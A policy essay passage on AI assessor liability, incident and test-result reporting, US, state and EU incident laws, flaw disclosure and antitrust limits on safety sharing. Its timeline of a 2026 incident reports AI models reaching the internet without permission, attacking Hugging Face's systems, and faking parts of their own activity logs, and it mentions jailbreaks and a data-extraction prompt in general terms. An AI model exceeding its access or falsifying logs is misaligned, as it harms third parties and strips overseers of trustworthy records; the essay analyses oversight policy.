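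An AI assessor could easily be in a similar position. It might review a developer's documents, report that the safeguards looked sound, and later learn that the company had switched them off for some customers. If assessors had to pay for all the resulting harm, few organisations would take the work. A small non-profit like METR could not survive one large damages award. The remaining assessors would be big firms with good insurance, and they might write reports so cautious that nobody could use them. But an assessor that never has to pay for its mistakes has less reason to check whether a developer's account is true.

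It would be fairer to hold assessors responsible for how they work than for whether their predictions come true. An assessor should be liable for claiming to have run tests it did not run, hiding a conflict of interest or ignoring an obvious warning. It should not have to pay damages for a judgement that was reasonable given the methods of the time but turned out to be wrong. A law could cap damages for ordinary carelessness at some multiple of the assessor's fee, with no cap for fraud. Since METR often works unpaid, the cap would need a fixed minimum, perhaps backed by public insurance.

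American courts already make a similar distinction for the government's own assessors. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a child had caught polio from a vaccine, and his family argued that officials had licensed it without first receiving the required test data. The Supreme Court let the case continue because officials have no discretion to skip a required step. People generally can't sue over a policy judgement that the rules leave to officials. By the same reasoning, the US testing centre would be hard to sue over its work on AI models, because its agreements with developers are voluntary and few rules require it to run particular tests.

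## Reporting results and incidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI took another four days to realise that its own models were responsible. Until then, neither company could respond properly because each lacked information the other had.

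### Who needs to know what, and when

Assessors and developers have three kinds of information to report. A test result describes what a model could do, so it is most useful before somebody decides whether to release the model. Other people could exploit a flaw as soon as they hear about it, so the developer needs time to fix it before it becomes public. An incident has already caused harm or nearly done so, and the people affected need to know quickly, even if nobody understands the cause yet.

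The following timetable is a suggestion, and no law requires all of it.

| Who | Test results | A flaw found by an outsider | An incident or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | At once, in full | At once, in full | At once, including the managers who can stop the work |
| The government | Before release, if the model is near a threshold | At once if it threatens public safety | Within days, or within hours if lives are at risk |
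| Other developers | At release, in general terms | Early, if their models may have the same flaw | Within days, with enough detail to search their own records |
| Users and affected organisations | At release | When they can do something about it | At once, if it involves their data or systems |
| The public | At release, without dangerous detail | After a repair or a fixed deadline | A short notice soon and a full account later |

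Other developers are an easily overlooked audience for incident reports. OpenAI's public disclosure led Anthropic to search its own old test transcripts, where it found three incidents.

### How the US government stopped publishing

In 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of their joint tests. Their report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in November, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and their report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December. The institutes tested each model in biology, cyberattacks and software development, compared it with others, and acknowledged that they had limited time. The reports came out too late to affect either release, but other researchers could examine the methods.

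The US institute's successor, CAISI, published its evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It also reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

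ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. This was supposed to be a pause while agencies carried out the June order on testing, but they finished the testing framework at the start of August, so at least part of the reason for the pause no longer applies.

Members of both parties objected. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that this research helps American companies that build models and benchmarks (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). On 4 August five Senate Democrats asked the administration about its opaque standards for judging whether a model threatens national security (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). On 13 August Representative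 Ro Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain by 1 September why officials had blocked CAISI's reports and removed two of its directors (Khanna, 2026).

The halt may not have been total. Khanna's letter cites a preliminary finding by CAISI and UK AISI that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But in a press release about the letter, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP complain that CAISI no longer publishes findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. If officials publish some results and hold back others without explanation, readers can't tell whether a missing result was dangerous or just inconvenient. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration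 has also refused to release key documents about its unpublished testing framework, despite having reached an agreement with a non-profit that sued for records.

### What to publish and what to withhold

Testers have good reasons to keep some of their results private, as well as their test questions. A complete report on biological misuse might contain the instructions that the model's safeguards are meant to block, and companies will show testers less if they expect their trade secrets to be published.

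ABC News contrasts AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. The contrast is fair but incomplete, because a detailed account of a jailbreak, unlike crash data, helps people repeat it.

Secrecy causes practical problems too. A developer can't check its own model for a problem it has never heard of. A hospital choosing between two models can't take the results into account, and independent researchers can't point out when testers gave a model too few attempts. Secrecy also makes it hard for the testing centre to show that its work is good, which probably weakens its requests to Congress for more money.

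Most test reports mix harmless information with dangerous information, and testers can usually separate the two. Suppose government testers find that a model can guide a trained biologist through making a virus. They could publish the model's version, the test dates, the hours of expert work and whether the safeguards were on. They could also report that experts compared the model's advice with a known laboratory procedure, and that the model crossed the threshold. They would share the name of the virus, the prompts and the model's answers only with the developer and officials with clearance. Readers could then judge how hard the testers had tried, without learning anything that would help an attacker.

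Sometimes even publishing the verdict is risky for a while, because announcing that a model is easy to jailbreak invites people to try. Testers can then wait for a fix before publishing, as long as they set a publication date in advance so that the developer can't delay indefinitely. Another option is to withhold the models' names, as UK AISI did in its 2025 trends report when it compared how long its experts needed to jailbreak two models. The comparison showed readers that safeguards had improved, but it didn't help customers choose a model.

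Someone also has to check that officials withhold only the findings they should. The government could publish its criteria for withholding findings, and the Commerce Department's inspector general could check a sample of those withheld each year.

### What the incident laws require

According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term identically. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm: death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophe, on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls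 or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and sets specific deadlines.

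| | California | New York | EU, under the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour notice | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
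| What becomes public | An anonymised yearly summary | A yearly report by the new office | Nothing automatically |

California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires an incident report to include only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York requires the same information, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The EU code requires more, including the chain of events and the developer's response. It also requires further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

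New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents may be less strict than it looks beside California's 15-day deadline. According to the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours begin when the developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred. On that wording, a company that took three weeks to make that determination and then reported within three days would be on time.

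Members of the public can also send reports to California through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Developers' individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor its first yearly summary by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

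### The Hugging Face incident, day by day

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The attack dates are from a timeline that Fortune (2026) compiled with information from Hugging Face, and the dates of the companies' early contacts are from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the companies knew | What others learned |
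|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw models reach the internet when they should not have | Nothing |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened an internal security incident but did not grasp its wider meaning | Nothing |
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose | Hugging Face told the public |
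| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to start a wider investigation | Nothing |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its models to the attack | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI was still investigating | OpenAI told the public |
| 27–30 July | Both companies had found more | Hugging Face published and corrected a detailed account, and OpenAI disclosed access to accounts at four other services |
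| 26 August | OpenAI had finished its technical report | OpenAI published it, and METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation |

The worst delay was inside OpenAI, where almost eight weeks passed between the first signs in late May and 20 July. The leaders who handled the July security incident did not know how significant the earlier signs were. OpenAI discovered its role almost by accident. On 16 July it had asked Hugging Face about the attack, apparently without suspecting its own models. On 20 July it asked for help with what it thought was a separate problem, and Hugging Face's reply showed that both companies were investigating the same attack.

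Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told the public within about a day, which meant reporting before all the facts were in. Hugging Face's notices were also incomplete at first. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first one reported access to limited internal datasets while the company was still assessing the effects on customers. The company added findings about customer content on 27 July and corrected a claim about third parties on 30 July. A rule that required a complete and final report would probably have delayed the first warning.

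The public account still has gaps. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how effectively it had responded. Most of what the public knows about the missed signs in May therefore comes from OpenAI. California's attorney general has opened an investigation, which could cover the questions that the invited investigators agreed not to pursue.

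### How the deadlines would have worked

When a deadline expires depends heavily on when the developer "discovered" the incident. In the table, we assume for now that each rule was in force and covered the incident.

| If the clock had started on | New York's 72 hours | The EU code's 5 days | California's 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May, around the first signs | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 5 July, the internal security incident | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
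| 20 July, the link to Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

If the deadlines are counted from 20 July, OpenAI's public statement came before all of them, though a public statement is not the same as a report to the authorities. New York would have had its report a day before the attack on Hugging Face began if the count started on 5 July. But OpenAI's managers did not yet understand at that point what they had found, so even a conscientious company would have had no reason to think that the 72-hour period had started.

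A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives it no reason to look harder for incidents. OpenAI concluded that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Lawmakers could instead start the deadline when a developer had enough evidence that it should have recognised the incident. That moment would be harder to prove, but the rule would give companies a reason to pass warnings on to senior staff.

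Neither state law led to a report. New York's was not yet in force. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, so the incident could qualify only under the deception clause. In July, Arnold and Llerena had doubted that it qualified, partly because public reports did not show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing, and partly because the link to a future catastrophe was weak.

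METR's August findings weaken the first of these doubts. According to Mission Local, METR found that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow gave his view 16 days before METR published this finding. The second doubt remains, so California might well reach the same conclusion today. Still, the case shows that the clause is awkward to apply, because officials need a detailed investigation to decide whether an incident is reportable, but they are supposed to learn from the report that an investigation is needed.

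The EU code fits better, because a cyberattack counts as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI could still argue that it didn't have to report the attack, because the AI Act mainly covers models on the market and an internal research model carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun to release in June, played a smaller part. OpenAI's August summary doesn't mention a report to the AI Office, but the public wouldn't necessarily hear about one.

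### Widening the duty without flooding the office

San Francisco Public Press reported that New York's original bill covered events such as a model's escape or a loss of control that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if they had not yet led to harm. The governor's amendments brought the law into line with California's instead.

OpenAI now wants California's AI law strengthened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It made the request on 24 August, a week before the legislature's session ended (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026), which left almost no time to act. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, also concluded that the state will need to make sure it receives enough information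 about serious incidents.

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour and security failures that have not hurt anyone. For most incidents, a developer could send a simple notice first and a full report after dealing with the emergency. The agency would need the power to adjust the rules and demand more detail.

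The Office of Emergency Services has a reasonable objection to requiring too many reports. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. An office with few AI specialists could miss an important report among hundreds of trivial ones. A broad duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems, since those that search their records thoroughly will have more to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies can't avoid reporting by testing less, and letting companies report some incidents anonymously.

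In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others since 1976 on behalf of the regulator, including reports of near misses. It removes the names before sharing what it learns. Somebody who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system receives about 100,000 reports a year. Anonymity would be much harder with only a handful of AI developers, but a separate body that collects near misses and cannot punish anyone might hear things that a regulator would not. California could start by requiring a short notice whenever a model gets into somebody else's systems without permission, and leave smaller near misses to a voluntary scheme. Without the mandatory notice, the state's first yearly summary may omit the best-known AI incident of 2026.

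### Flaws that outsiders find

A researcher who discovers a flaw in a chatbot often has no obvious place to report it. They might email one developer, post the flaw on social media or keep quiet. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposes a system based on how people report security bugs. The group includes specialists in software security, AI and law.

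A system for reporting AI flaws can have three parts. The first is a standard report form, along with good-faith rules on what researchers may do while investigating. On the form, the researcher states which system and version has the flaw, how to reproduce it, which policy it violates, who it could harm and how often it occurs. In the second part, developers run disclosure programmes that accept reports on a broad range of problems, not only security, and protect researchers who follow the rules. The third is a coordination centre that passes each report to every company that may need it.

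Software has had something similar since 1988, when Carnegie Mellon University set up a centre to coordinate the response to computer security problems. A researcher who finds a flaw typically tells the software's maker privately, allows a fixed period for a repair, often 90 days, and then publishes. The delay protects users while the maker works on the repair, and the deadline keeps the maker from ignoring the report.

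Telling a developer about a flaw before publishing it has already worked in AI. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that a simple prompt could make ChatGPT reproduce parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later.

The coordination centre matters more for AI than the comparison with software might suggest, because the same jailbreak often works on models from several companies. If a researcher tells only one company and publishes once it has fixed the problem, users of the other models are exposed. A centre could warn all the developers on the same day. It would also need to warn companies that have built products on those models, since they may have to change their own filters.

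Disclosure deadlines used for software are harder to apply to AI models, because weak safeguards are harder to repair than ordinary bugs and retraining a model can change its behaviour elsewhere. A fixed deadline is still useful, but when it arrives the researcher may have to describe the flaw and how often it occurs without publishing the working prompt.

The scheme also depends on developers agreeing about what counts as a flaw. Most would accept a report that their model helps with a cyberattack. A report that the model gives worse medical advice in Kiswahili than in English may be just as important, but a company could dismiss it as an ordinary limitation. A standard form would at least leave a record that the company had dismissed it.

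### What competitors may tell one another

Developers can also warn one another directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. If one company discovers a new way to get past safeguards against biological misuse, for example, it can tell the others before criminals try it on their models.

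This can be faster than going through a government, and companies may say more when they know it will stay confidential. But outsiders can't tell how often members use the agreement or how much they hold back, and developers outside the Forum may never get the warning. By contrast, when OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident, any developer could check its own records.

Competition law limits what companies can do together. In the United States it prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are particularly harsh on competitors that agree to fix prices or limit output. Sharing technical details of a threat carries much less legal risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

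Suppose company A finds a jailbreak and tells company B that it also works on B's model. If each company decides for itself what to do, the legal risk is small. If they agree to postpone their next models for a month, they have limited what customers can buy, and a court may rule against the agreement even if they had a good safety reason. Exchanging release dates or prices during a safety meeting would be risky even without an agreement.

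In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies broke the law when their leaders publicly supported slowing AI development, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Filing a lawsuit doesn't establish that there was an agreement, and several executives can hold the same opinion without having made one. The suit concerns slowing development, not warnings about flaws, but it gives company lawyers a reason to be nervous about any meeting where competitors discuss safety, especially if they might also discuss pausing.

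Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on whether such a waiver was needed in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber is a business group and the experts chose whether to respond, so their views may not represent the profession.

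Guidance from regulators seems enough for sharing flaws and incidents, which the law probably allows already. Regulators could list the topics that companies may discuss, require a neutral organisation to run the exchange, and offer a quick opinion on difficult cases. Guidance would not be enough for a joint pause, because it doesn't stop a private customer from suing. Companies that want to slow down together would need a law that permits it, or a government order that applies to all of them.
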